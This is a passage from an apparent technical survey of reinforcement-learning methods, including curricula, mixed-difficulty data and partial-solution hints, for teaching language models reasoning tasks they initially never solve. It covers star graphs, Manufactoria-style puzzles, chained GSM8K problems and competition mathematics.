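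Prakash and Buvanesh then used Dr. GRPO to train two stronger helpers. One trained only on five-by-five graphs and solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten graphs. The other trained on an equal mixture of both sizes and solved about 85%. With these helpers, about 50% and 60% of the step scores, respectively, were no longer zero. The model still failed to learn the task, and its answers often ended up repeating the same characters or words until they reached the length limit.

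Setlur and colleagues recommend a helper that is neither too weak nor too strong and that behaves somewhat like the model in training. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that their helpers were too different from it. Noise is another possible reason. If a helper's true success rate is 50% both before and after a step, two estimates from three continuations each will still differ 69% of the time. A non-zero score may therefore be due only to noise, and the factor of 5 amplifies it.

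Best-of-N-aware training, by Chow and colleagues, rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage it to try different approaches. If f is the probability that an attempt fails, the method uses these weights for correct and wrong rollouts:

g⁺ = N f^(N−1) / (1 − f^N)

g⁻ = N (1 − f^(N−1)) / (1 − f^N)

With N = 8 and f = 0.99, a correct rollout has a weight of about 97 and a wrong one about 7. The large weight for a rare success has no effect if no rollout succeeds. Training then only pushes the model strongly away from its own answers, with no correct answer to move towards.

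Prakash and Buvanesh applied this method to five-by-five graphs, which Dr. GRPO can learn. The answers grew longer and again degenerated into repetition. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero. On these graphs, the method did worse than plain Dr. GRPO, which it was meant to improve.

All four methods did learn the three-by-three task. At a starting success rate of 20%, about 67% of groups of five contain both successes and failures. VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO, but each took about five times as long. On the hard task, Prakash and Buvanesh gave VinePPO and progress rewards about five times as much training time to make up for their slower iterations.

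The three-by-three results make a simple programming error unlikely, but other versions of these methods might still work better. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write some of the implementations themselves. They estimated the helper's success rate from a few continuations, whereas Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict it. Prakash and Buvanesh also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, which favours the model's most likely words. A higher temperature would have produced more varied attempts and perhaps an occasional success.

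### Which easier graphs helped

The successful remedy changed only the training data. Prakash and Buvanesh went back to Dr. GRPO and trained on ten-by-ten graphs mixed with equal shares of easier ones. They tested the model on ten-by-ten graphs not used in training.

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Branches to choose from | Links on the correct path | Held-out ten-by-ten graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
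| None | – | – | Not learned |
| Two branches of length five | 2 | 4 | Not learned |
| Five branches of length two | 5 | 1 | Not learned |
| Five branches of length five | 5 | 4 | Learned (about 85% solved) |
| All three easier sizes | 2 or 5 | 1 or 4 | Learned |

In both unsuccessful mixtures, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5. The model had learned to solve the easy half of the data but still failed on the hard half.

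The model's written reasoning gives some idea of what it learned from each easy set. After training with two-branch graphs, it often explored two branches and then gave an answer, even when the graph had ten. After training with branches of length two, it looked up the answer in the list of edges. The length includes the centre, so the correct answer on these graphs is always the start followed by the destination, and the model never has to search. On harder graphs, it showed no sign of going back to try another branch. Five-by-five graphs require the model both to follow a branch for several links and to try several branches.

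Checking only two branches cannot fully explain the first failure. A model that correctly checked two of the ten branches would find the destination about one time in five, which would give Dr. GRPO plenty of mixed groups to learn from. The model probably also made mistakes following the longer branches or searching the much longer list of edges. Five-by-five graphs have the same four-link paths as the two-branch graphs but 20 edges instead of eight, so they may also have given better practice at finding the right edge in a long list.

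The clearest evidence of transfer comes from the helper that trained only on five-by-five graphs, which solved about 65% of ten-by-ten graphs. At that success rate, 88% of groups of five attempts contain both successes and failures, so training on the hard graphs becomes practical. The mixture reached about 85%, which suggests that the hard graphs helped once the model could sometimes solve them.

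The unsuccessful mixtures used the same algorithm and the same proportion of easy graphs, so extra easy data alone does not explain the improvement. Memorised answers do not explain it either, because the test graphs were new.

### The mix-everything recipe

It is hard to know in advance which easy tasks will help, so Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the ten-by-ten graphs with all three easier sizes in equal shares. The training reward rose to 1.0, and the model began to solve held-out ten-by-ten graphs. They recommend adding every available easier version of a task instead of searching for the right difficulty.

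The experiment supports this recipe only in part. The full mixture included five-by-five graphs, which already worked without the other two sizes. The result therefore shows that the unhelpful graphs did not prevent learning, at least when they made up half of the data, but not that easy tasks can work together when none of them helps by itself. A mixture of graphs with two branches, graphs with branches of length two, and ten-by-ten graphs, without any five-by-five graphs, would have tested that.

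Easy tasks may also do more harm when they have less in common with the hard one. *POPE* (2026) found that mixing in an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on a hard problem in competition mathematics. All star graphs share a solution procedure, so interference is probably less likely than in a broad collection of mathematics problems.

### Reusable skills as an explanation

Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the easier graphs teach the model skills, or correlated actions, which are sequences of tokens it learns to produce together. Examples are following a branch to its end without inventing an edge and then returning to the centre, and trying every branch in turn. A model with these skills can search by combining a few familiar routines instead of finding a long sequence of individual tokens by chance. They caution that these skills are human descriptions of whatever behaviour the training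 actually reinforces.

Such a skill could carry over in the same way as in the ten-step task described earlier, except that the model must also choose a branch. If it picks one at random and follows each link correctly with probability q, it solves a five-by-five graph with probability (q^4)/5 and a ten-by-ten graph with probability (q^9)/10.

| Chance of following a link correctly | Five-by-five solved | Ten-by-ten solved | Mixed groups on ten-by-ten (G = 5) |
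|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 6.3% | 28% |

Once the model starts getting rewards on the larger graphs, it can also learn to check several branches before it answers, so it is no longer limited to the success rate of guessing. The calculation doesn't account for edges being harder to find in a longer list, so the true starting success rate on the larger graphs may be even lower.

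Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that, for a simplified model and a related graph puzzle, learning becomes infeasible as the graphs grow if the training data contains too few simple examples.

The held-out test shows that the model learned a method that works on new graphs. But all the graphs came from the same generator, and the same procedure solves each of them, with only the numbers and the order of the edges changing. The test therefore measures transfer from smaller to larger versions of one puzzle. Competition mathematics has no such single procedure, and two equally difficult problems may need entirely different ideas.

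Prakash and Buvanesh acknowledge that their results may not extend to mathematics or programming. They tested only one model, although they expect similar results from other models on puzzles that are hard enough for those models. They did not look for the best proportions of easy and hard graphs. Their method also works only if the model can already solve some of the easier tasks. Their conclusion that easy examples "consistently" enable learning is broader than their results, since two of the three easy sets had no effect on the hard task when used alone.

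### Other ways to get the first success

Training the model on a stronger model's correct solutions before reinforcement learning also helped with this puzzle, as Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report in a blog post about the experiment. They left this step out of the main comparison because they wanted to study what reinforcement learning could do without such solutions. They also note that the step ties later training to the kinds of solution in the examples.

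A later method is meant to learn from all-fail groups without changing the data. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 mathematics problems and examined its failed rollouts. On problems the model soon solved, it had been less certain about its next word early in the answer. For each rollout, they calculated the ratio of the average uncertainty in the first fifth of the text to the average over the whole text. Their method penalises failures with a high ratio more strongly. They argue that a small update can more easily redirect the model where it still assigns reasonable probability to several continuations.

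This ranking gives an all-fail group a non-zero gradient and adds information that a uniform penalty lacks. Zhu and colleagues report that pass@256 rose by 10.0 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025. Each test has 30 questions, so the gains are about three and two questions, respectively.

Measurements by Zhu and colleagues also show that luck can easily be mistaken for a breakthrough. Over a short stretch of training, the model went from no correct answers in 64 rollouts to at least one on about 120 training problems, and from at least one to none on about 116 others. The model could probably already solve many of these problems on rare occasions. The method may help it find such solutions sooner, but they tested it on mathematics and not on star graphs, where the other changes to the algorithm had failed.

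In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on larger star graphs with 25 branches of length 20. Before training, the model solved none of 50 graphs in 16 attempts each. Picking a random branch on each attempt and following it correctly would have solved about half of them at least once. With ordinary reinforcement learning and no easier graphs, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps, then began to rise.

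The model's true success rate was therefore probably very low but not zero. At the 95% confidence level, 800 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 0.4%. Each training step used 256 rollouts, so a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would produce a correct answer about every 39 steps. This weakens the case that easier graphs are necessary. Whether training on hard graphs alone gets started can depend on the model, the number of rollouts and how long the experimenters keep training.

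Tiwari and colleagues also got the reward to start rising sooner, at around step 50, by having another language model, GPT-5.2, rewrite the instructions that came with each puzzle. GPT-5.2 read failed attempts and used feedback on where the proposed path had gone wrong. With the early versions of the instructions, the model solved only a few graphs, but this was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. The method needs a stronger model and feedback more detailed than a binary reward, whereas Prakash and Buvanesh needed only a generator that could make smaller graphs.

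## Tasks built from simpler skills, and the order of training

A larger star graph is harder because it has both longer paths and more branches. Other experiments use tasks whose difficulty depends mainly on how many simple steps or skills they combine. An experimenter can then make a stepping stone by leaving steps out, and can choose how far apart in difficulty the tasks are.

These experiments bear on two easily confused claims. The first is that the training data must contain easier tasks, and the second is that the model must train on those tasks before the harder ones. The star-graph mixtures supported only the first claim, because the model saw graphs of every size throughout training. Supporting the second requires an experiment that gives two models the same tasks in different orders.

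### Puzzles that the model never solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of synthetic programming tasks. Some come from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 Flash game in which the player designs a factory to sort robots. Each robot carries a tape with a row of coloured marks. The factory can remove the first mark, send the robot along a route that depends on that mark's colour, and add a mark to the end of the tape. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing these factories and wrote 14 new families of puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions.

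In the puzzle family studied most closely, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as one blue mark followed by three red ones. The family had 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the starting model, failed them in all 128 rollouts per puzzle. Training made no progress with a binary reward for handling every test tape correctly.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test tapes it handled correctly, so a group of wrong programs could still provide a training signal. The partial-credit score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. One likely reason is that a program can earn a fair amount of credit without checking for the pattern, because a program that rejects every robot still passes all the tests in which rejection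 is correct.

At this point, Sun and colleagues switched back to the binary reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the trained model's pass@k on the family came close to 100%. They call this grokking, a term for abrupt improvement after a long period without visible progress.

Some rollouts probably earned rewards during the long plateau. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts. Even at a success rate of one in 10,000, a correct program would turn up about every 13 steps. The warm-up on partial credit may only have raised the success rate from zero to a very low level, which was enough for training on the binary reward to make progress.

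Sun and colleagues print two programs, one from before training and one from after, that show what the model learned. The first factory rejected the robot at the first wrong colour, so it checked only whether the tape began with the pattern. After a mismatch, the trained model's factory went back to an earlier stage of the search and kept looking. The first program also left out keywords that the new language requires, so part of the initial failure may have come from unfamiliar syntax, which partial credit could help correct.

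The same warm-up failed on a harder family of puzzles, in which the factory has to put given marks at the front of the tape. A factory can add marks only at the end, so it has to add the new marks there and then move all the original marks behind them. Partial credit rose slightly, but no program passed every test.

Sun and colleagues also tried to replace partial credit with easier puzzles. They trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on the target family. In one intermediate family, the factory had to accept tapes that matched a repeating pattern, and in the other it had to read the colours as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. The two were about equally hard for the four language models that the researchers used to rate difficulty.

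The model learned to solve nearly all the target puzzles after training on repeating patterns, but its success rate stayed low after training on binary numbers. The two runs used similar numbers of intermediate puzzles, 560 and 535, and both moved from easy to hard, so the difference came from what the model learned from the intermediate puzzles. Searching for a pattern and matching a repeating pattern need similar factories, while comparing numbers needs a different one. This experiment shows that suitable easier tasks can replace partial credit, but not that they have to come first, because no run mixed all the puzzle families together.

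### Which skills carried over to new programs

The new puzzles in the pattern-search family differ from the training puzzles only in the pattern to find. To test wider transfer, Sun and colleagues used another part of DELTA, in which the model writes a program that predicts where a bouncing object will be at a given time. The model trained on 1,000 basic scenes of each of six kinds: scenes with a rotating container, a rotating object, a moving container, gravity, several containers, or several objects.

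In this experiment, the base model could already solve some basic scenes, so Sun and colleagues used the binary reward from the start. After about 200 steps with little reward, the success rate on the training scenes jumped to around 70%. They then tested the model on new scenes.

| Test scenes | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Basic scenes like those in training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder) | 50–75% |
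| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Combinations of features trained separately | 60–70% |
| Special scenes with perfectly periodic motion | Near 0% |

The combinations are the most encouraging result, because the base model solved almost none of them. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easy to combine, since code for a moving container and code for gravity, for example, can go in the same simulator. In mathematics, combining two methods often requires a new plan. The harder scenes use faster objects, smaller containers and shapes with more sides, and performance fell steadily as these changes accumulated.

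Sun and colleagues attribute the failure on periodic motion to an inability to find a qualitatively new kind of solution. But a fully correct simulator would predict periodic motion as well as any other kind. The failure may therefore have occurred because the trained programs were only approximately right, or because these questions had a different format.

### Chains of word problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made long problems by joining short ones. They used GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems, and inserted each answer into the next problem. In their example, the money Weng earns from babysitting sets the price of Betty's wallet, and the amount Betty still needs sets the length of James's letter. The model receives the whole chain at once, and its reward depends only on the final answer.

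The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved 82.8% of single problems. If mistakes were independent, it would solve about 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues therefore separate the skill of solving one problem from the skill of carrying results forward. They write the chance of still being correct after problem j as

sⱼ = p · σⱼ · sⱼ₋₁

Here p is the success rate on a single problem and σⱼ is the extra reliability needed at position j of the chain. For the starting model, the figures imply that σ₂ is about 0.51. Further training on single problems alone raised p to 86.8% but left σ₂ at about 0.49, so it did not teach the model to connect the problems.

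The curriculum started with single problems, then moved to chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 training steps at each length. Motwani and colleagues compared it with three controls that used the same amount of compute. One used only single problems, one used only chains of five, and one used an equal mixture of all five lengths. The table gives percentage accuracy on new chains.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Single problems only | Chains of five only | Equal mixture | Curriculum |
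|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 12.7 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 2.0 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

The curriculum raised σ₂ to about 0.79, so the model learned to carry results forward. Much of what it learned on shorter chains transferred to longer ones. After training on chains of up to four problems, the model solved 9.2% of chains of five, and the last stage raised this only to 9.8%. It also solved 2% to 4% of chains of six, seven and eight problems, which it never trained on. It still solved more of these than the starting model when both had 128 attempts.

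At the start of training, the success rate on the longest training chains was 3.6%, so about a quarter of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one correct answer. The failure of the model trained only on chains of five therefore shows that learning was inefficient, but it does not show what would happen if the success rate started at zero.

The comparison with the equal mixture is weak evidence that mixing the lengths cannot work, at least until someone successfully repeats the mixed run. Both models trained on the same five lengths, so order seems to matter, but the mixture also cut accuracy on chains of two from 35.1% to 12.7%, while accuracy on single problems stayed the same. Missing rewards cannot explain this drop, because at a starting rate of 35%, 97% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. Motwani and colleagues point out that the answers in their control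 runs quickly lost variety, which can stop improvement but would not alone make the model so much worse. The mixed run may have needed different training settings.

Motwani and colleagues also tested the curriculum model on benchmarks it had not trained on, from similar word problems to logic puzzles and questions about long texts. They compared it with a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on single GSM8K problems.

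| Unseen benchmark | Before training | Single problems | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| GSM-Symbolic P2 (longer word problems) | 43.1% | 47.6% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Propositional logic | 22.9% | 12.4% | 47.1% |
| Largest island in a grid | 15.0% | 17.0% | 22.5% |
| LongBench-v2 (questions on long texts) | 35.0% | 35.3% | 37.9% |

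The doubling on AIME 2024 is about 1.6 more correct answers out of 30, averaged over 32 attempts at the test. The larger gains on logic fit the idea that the model got better at tracking intermediate results. Accuracy fell slightly on a geometry task, from 3.7% to 2.6%, and on a task based on the Game of Life, from 76.2% to 74.9%. These tests did not include the models trained on the equal mixture or only on chains of five, so they show that chained problems can help with unfamiliar tasks, but not that the order of the chains was responsible.

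Motwani and colleagues support the curriculum with a proof. When only the final answer earns a reward, the strength of the training signal relative to its noise is proportional to N · s, where N is the number of rollouts and s is the success rate on the full chain. Because s shrinks exponentially as the chain grows, training directly on long chains takes exponentially more rollouts per update. Adding one problem at a time, after the model has mastered the shorter chain, keeps s high, and the number of rollouts needed grows only linearly with length. The proof compares this schedule only with training on the longest chains, not with training on a mixture, so it too does not show whether order matters.

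### Why a mixture can create its own curriculum

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a model trains on a mixture of task lengths with no schedule. The model is given a starting state and a list of L instructions to apply in order, and it earns a reward of 1 if the final state is right. It can already carry out any single instruction, but it has to learn where on the list to find the next one.

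The model finds instructions through attention, which lets a transformer give some parts of its input more weight than others. At first, it gives every instruction equal weight. Huang and colleagues prove that it can still learn short lists of instructions from the final reward alone. Beyond a critical length, the initial gradient becomes exponentially small. The model still earns some rewards, because a random guess among d possible states has a 1/d chance of being right, but these lucky answers provide almost no information about the correct steps. Training on worked solutions avoids this problem because it gives feedback on each step.

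Once the model has begun to learn, the success rate and the gradient follow

success rate ≈ 1/d + (1 − 1/d) · Δᴸ

gradient ∝ Δᴸ · (1 − Δ)

Δ is the probability of taking the correct step minus the probability of moving to an unrelated state. The factor Δᴸ keeps the gradient tiny while a long list is still too difficult, as in the ten-step example at the start of the report. The factor 1 − Δ makes the gradient small again when the model has almost nothing left to learn.

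Lists of all lengths require the same attention skill, but longer lists demand more of it. Suppose the correct instruction gets 100 times as much weight as each wrong one. It then receives 96% of the total attention on a list of five, 88% on a list of 15, and only 69% on a list of 45, because the longer lists contain more wrong instructions. On the longest list, the model also has to repeat the search 45 times without a mistake. A model skilled enough to solve the short list can therefore be far from skilled enough to solve the long one.

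The main theorems describe how training moves from one length to the next. Let R be the ratio between neighbouring lengths in the mixture.

- If R is moderate, such as 2 or 3, the longer list starts to produce a useful gradient while the model is still improving on the shorter one. Progress passes from one length to the next without a long stop. Huang and colleagues call this a relay.
- If R is very large, the model almost masters the shorter list before the longer one produces any useful gradient. By then the shorter list has little left to teach, so the skill improves very slowly. The success rate on the longer list stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

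Up to logarithmic factors, the relay shortens the total training time by a factor of at least d^(C²/(C + R)), where C is the length of the shortest lists in the mixture. Smaller steps between lengths save more time. The theorem doesn't require training on the lengths in any particular order. The model learns easier tasks first because only they provide a useful gradient, which is why Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

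The test used a small network whose states were the positions on a 96-hour clock, with lists of instructions that moved the hand. The network learned lists of length five but made almost no progress when trained on length 15 or 45 alone. When it trained on all three lengths together, progress on the shorter lists led to progress on the longer ones. With a mixture of lengths five and 35, its performance on the longer lists stayed near zero until the run ended. This confirms the predicted long wait, but not the sudden rise predicted to follow it.

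They also trained language models to multiply two numbers of equal length, rewarding only the exact product. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned three- or four-digit multiplication within about 100 steps. When it trained on five-digit multiplication alone, it solved none of the 200 test problems at any point in 1,000 steps. The test allowed one attempt per problem, so a very small success rate could have gone unnoticed.

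Huang and colleagues then trained the model on two mixtures of lengths, one with numbers of every length from three to nine digits and the other with only three, six or nine. On the first mixture, the model learned the lengths one after another, and its accuracy on the hardest problems rose above zero. On the second, progress stalled for long periods and accuracy on the hardest problems stayed at zero. The intermediate lengths seem to have made the difference, because the hardest length for this model was nine digits in both mixtures and the first mixture contained fewer problems of that length.

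This is good evidence that suitable easier tasks and their spacing both matter. It conflicts with the experiment on word problems, where the mixture failed even though neighbouring chains differed by only one problem. Huang and colleagues' theory assumes that every length shares a single skill, so practice on short lists always helps with long ones. Motwani and colleagues' theory assumes instead that each position in the chain needs its own skill, which shorter chains cannot teach. Real tasks probably fall between these two cases.

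Huang and colleagues stress that their theory covers only the difficulty that comes from the number of steps, not from rare knowledge, planning or search.

### Experiments that change the order

Two studies test schedules more directly. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal et al., 2026) changed the order of deductive reasoning problems, and *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tested several schedules on GSM8K. Both began with models that could already solve many of the problems. The next table shows how much the starting points differ between experiments.

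| Experiment | Starting success on the hardest training tasks | What the experimenters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles (Sun and colleagues) | 0 in 128 rollouts per puzzle | The reward, or the kind of easier puzzle |
| Multiplication (Huang and colleagues) | Not reported; no progress on five digits alone | The lengths in the mixture |
| Chained word problems (Motwani and colleagues) | 3.6% | The lengths and their order |
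| Deductive arithmetic (Mordig and colleagues) | 4% to 98%, depending on model and task | The order |
| GSM8K schedules (Li and colleagues) | 66% on average over all problems | The order and the choice of problems |

Mordig and colleagues used three types of problem. In one, the model uses a chain of comparisons and transfers to work out how many objects each person has. In another, it adds up a list of quantities. The third is a logic puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The number of inference steps, quantities or characters sets the difficulty.

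The experiment compared five training orders, each with the same number of updates. The baseline drew problems of all difficulties at random. One schedule moved up one difficulty level at a time, and another moved down. The other two started with only the easiest or only the hardest level and gradually added the rest. Every schedule included easier tasks, so the schedules differed only in when those tasks appeared and in what proportion. The experiment covered six models with up to nine billion parameters.

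No training order was consistently better than random sampling. The table compares random order with the schedule that moved up one level at a time. The test problems were well above the training range, which stopped at five inference steps or ten quantities.

| Model and test problems | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 11 to 18 steps | 3% | 27% | 28% |
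| Llama-3.2-3B, 11 to 18 steps | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 11 to 18 steps | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 16 to 19 quantities | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 16 to 19 quantities | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16 to 19 quantities | 51% | 59% | 58% |

These results suggest that easier tasks help but don't have to come first. Given one attempt per problem, Llama-3.2-1B initially solved almost none of the 512 problems with 16 to 19 quantities. After training on shorter lists, in either order, it solved about half. The training transferred to harder problems of the same kind, as it did with the longer chains of word problems.

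The reward included partial credit. An arithmetic answer earned four points for being correct, one for following the required format and one for being a whole number. Wrong answers in the same group could therefore earn different rewards, so a group with no correct answer could still change the model. Such updates would reduce any advantage of starting with easy problems. Mordig and colleagues also note that they compared final accuracy after a fixed number of updates, so the model might still learn faster with one order than another. They did not test schedules that adapt to the model's progress.

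Li and colleagues examined adaptive schedules. How hard a problem is depends on the model, so a difficulty ranking made before training may soon be out of date. To measure this, they followed 1,495 GSM8K training problems while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the full collection. At 14 points, including the start, they sampled 32 rollouts for each problem.

The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%. Of the 270 problems that started with middling success rates, between 37.5% and 62.5%, only 56 were still in that range at the end. The overall ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the first and last measurements, where 1 would mean an identical order. A list of "medium" problems therefore goes out of date faster than a ranking from easy to hard.

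Many problems also seemed to become easier and then harder again, or the reverse. Li and colleagues counted a reversal when two successive changes of at least 12.5 percentage points went in opposite directions, ignoring smaller changes in between. By this measure, 53% of the problems reversed at least once. But chance alone could produce many of these reversals. If a problem's true success rate stays at 50%, the difference between two measurements with 32 rollouts each has a standard deviation of 12.5 points, the same as the threshold. When Li and colleagues raised the threshold to 25 points, only 5% of problems reversed. Average success clearly rose, but the evidence that individual problems move back and forth is much weaker.

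They then compared several ways of choosing training problems, with three runs each. One method used the whole collection without a schedule, while another sorted it from easy to hard before training and kept that order. The adaptive methods generated eight rollouts for each problem and used the problem only if the number of correct answers fell within a chosen range.

| Schedule | Average test accuracy |
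|---|---|
| No schedule | 64.4% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 65.2% |
| Always medium problems (3–5 correct out of 8) | 64.5% |
| Rising difficulty, up to 2–4 correct out of 8 | 65.9% |
| The same, then 100 more updates at 1–3 correct out of 8 | 64.1% |

Medium problems produce mixed groups most reliably, yet training on them throughout was hardly better than using no schedule. Moving on to somewhat harder problems helped, but continuing to even harder ones undid the gain. Both patterns appeared in all three runs, though the differences are small. Training with the best schedule led to about 19 more correct answers on the 1,319 test questions than training without a schedule.

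The adaptive schedules change which problems the model trains on as well as their order. The fixed order isolates the effect of order better because it uses the same problems as training without a schedule. It scored higher than training without a schedule in all three runs, by 0.8 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues report the best test score at any point in training for both methods, so each figure partly reflects luck. Order may therefore have had a small effect in their experiments, while Mordig and colleagues found no consistent effect.

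Neither study shows how the order of training matters when the model never solves the hard task. With a purely binary reward, a mixture then behaves partly like a curriculum, because only the easier problems give useful updates until the model first solves a hard one. The main drawback of mixing is wasted compute. If the model can't yet solve half of the problems, half of the rollouts contribute nothing. Training on the hard problems first and never returning to them would waste that whole stage. A direct test would start with a task that the model never solves in a large number of rollouts, use easier tasks already known to help, and compare a mixture with an easy-to-hard sequence at equal compute.

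## Starting from part of a solution

Software can generate smaller star graphs and shorter chains of word problems on demand, but competition mathematics has no such generator. Most competition problems do come with a written solution, so an experimenter can make a guided version of a hard problem by showing the model the first part of its solution, much as Salimans and Chen started their program near the end of a recorded game.

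### Two methods from 2025

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, introduced AdaBack, which adjusts the revealed share of the solution separately for each problem. The software keeps a lower and an upper limit on that share, which start at 0 and 1. It draws a share ρ at random between the limits, shows the model that fraction of the solution, and samples a group of continuations. It then compares the group's average reward with a threshold:

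- If the average is below the threshold, ρ becomes the new lower limit, so the model sees more next time.
- Otherwise, ρ becomes the new upper limit and the lower limit returns to 0, so the model sees less.

This amounts to a randomised binary search for the smallest hint that still lets the model succeed often enough. The software occasionally shows none of the solution so that the model also practises under test conditions.

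The argument for AdaBack is the same as for the cliff walk that Salimans and Chen analysed. Once the model has learned the last step of a solution, the software can hide one more step. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, hiding them one at a time turns one search with a success rate of p^n into n searches, each with a success rate of about p.

Amani and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. The model receives 16 bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair is free, so it can be 0 or 1. The second must be 1 if the input bits and free bits up to that point contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A random answer in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. They first trained Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 1,024 worked examples. When they then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward stayed at 0.1,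 which the model received just for using the right format. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in under 700 iterations and also solved new inputs.

They also tried R3, an earlier method that cuts the solutions at many points and mixes the resulting tasks in equal proportions. After more than 16,000 iterations, its test reward had reached only 0.8. Both methods used the same solutions, so on this task a schedule that adapted to the model clearly beat a fixed mixture. The difference was much smaller on ordinary mathematics problems, and R3 did slightly better on GSM8K.

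The next table gives the percentage accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on test problems. In one test, each question joins two GSM8K problems, and another test uses GSM8K rewritten in base 7.

| Training | MATH | Pairs of GSM8K problems | GSM8K in base 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 15.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Reproducing solutions, then reinforcement learning | 17.7 | 42.7 | 45.4 |
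| AdaBack | 19.1 | 49.2 | 43.9 |
| Reproducing solutions, then AdaBack | 19.9 | 42.2 | 49.9 |

On the paired problems, AdaBack's rise from 0% to 49.2% overstates the benefit of gradual hints, because ordinary reinforcement learning never saw the worked solutions. Compared with the fairer control in the second row, AdaBack scored 6.5 percentage points higher on the paired problems and 1.4 higher on MATH, but 1.5 lower in base 7. It didn't help when the model could already learn nearly all the training problems quickly, as with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH.

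In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a simpler schedule. They put the first half of a solution into the prompt, trained until performance levelled off, and then continued with only the first quarter. The hints came from DeepSeek-R1's final write-ups, not the much longer reasoning before them. From 220,000 problems, they selected the 26,000 that were hardest for a small model, then kept those that the model in training solved in at most four of eight attempts with the hint.

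QuestA trained Nemotron-1.5B, already a strong reasoner for its size, only on guided versions of questions. The model's accuracy without hints rose from 49.5% to 62.3% on AIME 2025, and from 31.6% to 41.7% on HMMT 2025, a harder competition organised by students at Harvard and MIT. That is about four more correct answers out of 30 on AIME and three more on HMMT. What the model learned therefore carried over to questions without hints. But these figures only compare the model with itself before training, so some of the gain may come from the extra training alone.

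Li and colleagues partly addressed this in a smaller experiment. They trained the same model on either about 4,000 easy problems, which it had solved in at least seven of eight attempts, or about 4,000 hard ones, which it had solved in at most one. Training on the easy problems lowered pass@k at large k, while training on the hard ones raised it slowly. Adding partial solutions to the hard problems sped up learning and gave higher accuracy throughout training.

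Their theory explains how training with a hint can help the model learn to write the part of the solution that the hint gives away. Suppose the model writes a usable first half once in 1,000 attempts and can finish from there once in 1,000. A complete solution then takes about a million attempts, but if a hint supplies the first half, finishing takes only about 1,000. Once the model has learned to finish reliably, it needs about another 1,000 unaided attempts to write a usable first half and complete the solution. The theory assumes that the model can occasionally write something like the hint by itself.

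### POPE and the shortest useful hint

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, January 2026) applied partial solutions to a more strictly selected set of problems. It used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 256 mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 rollouts. Each rollout could run to about 32,000 tokens, so it is unlikely that truncated answers alone made the problems look hard.

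POPE stands for privileged on-policy exploration. The hint is privileged because the model has it only during training, and the exploration is on-policy because the model writes every continuation itself. Training never rewards the model for reproducing the hint.

To choose a hint, Qu and colleagues cut each solution at a few evenly spaced points and let the base model continue from each one. They kept the shortest opening that led to at least one correct answer, because a long opening would leave the model too little to learn. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Each problem kept the same hint throughout training, unlike in AdaBack and QuestA. They instructed the model to study the partial solution, identify the steps already taken and continue from where it stopped.

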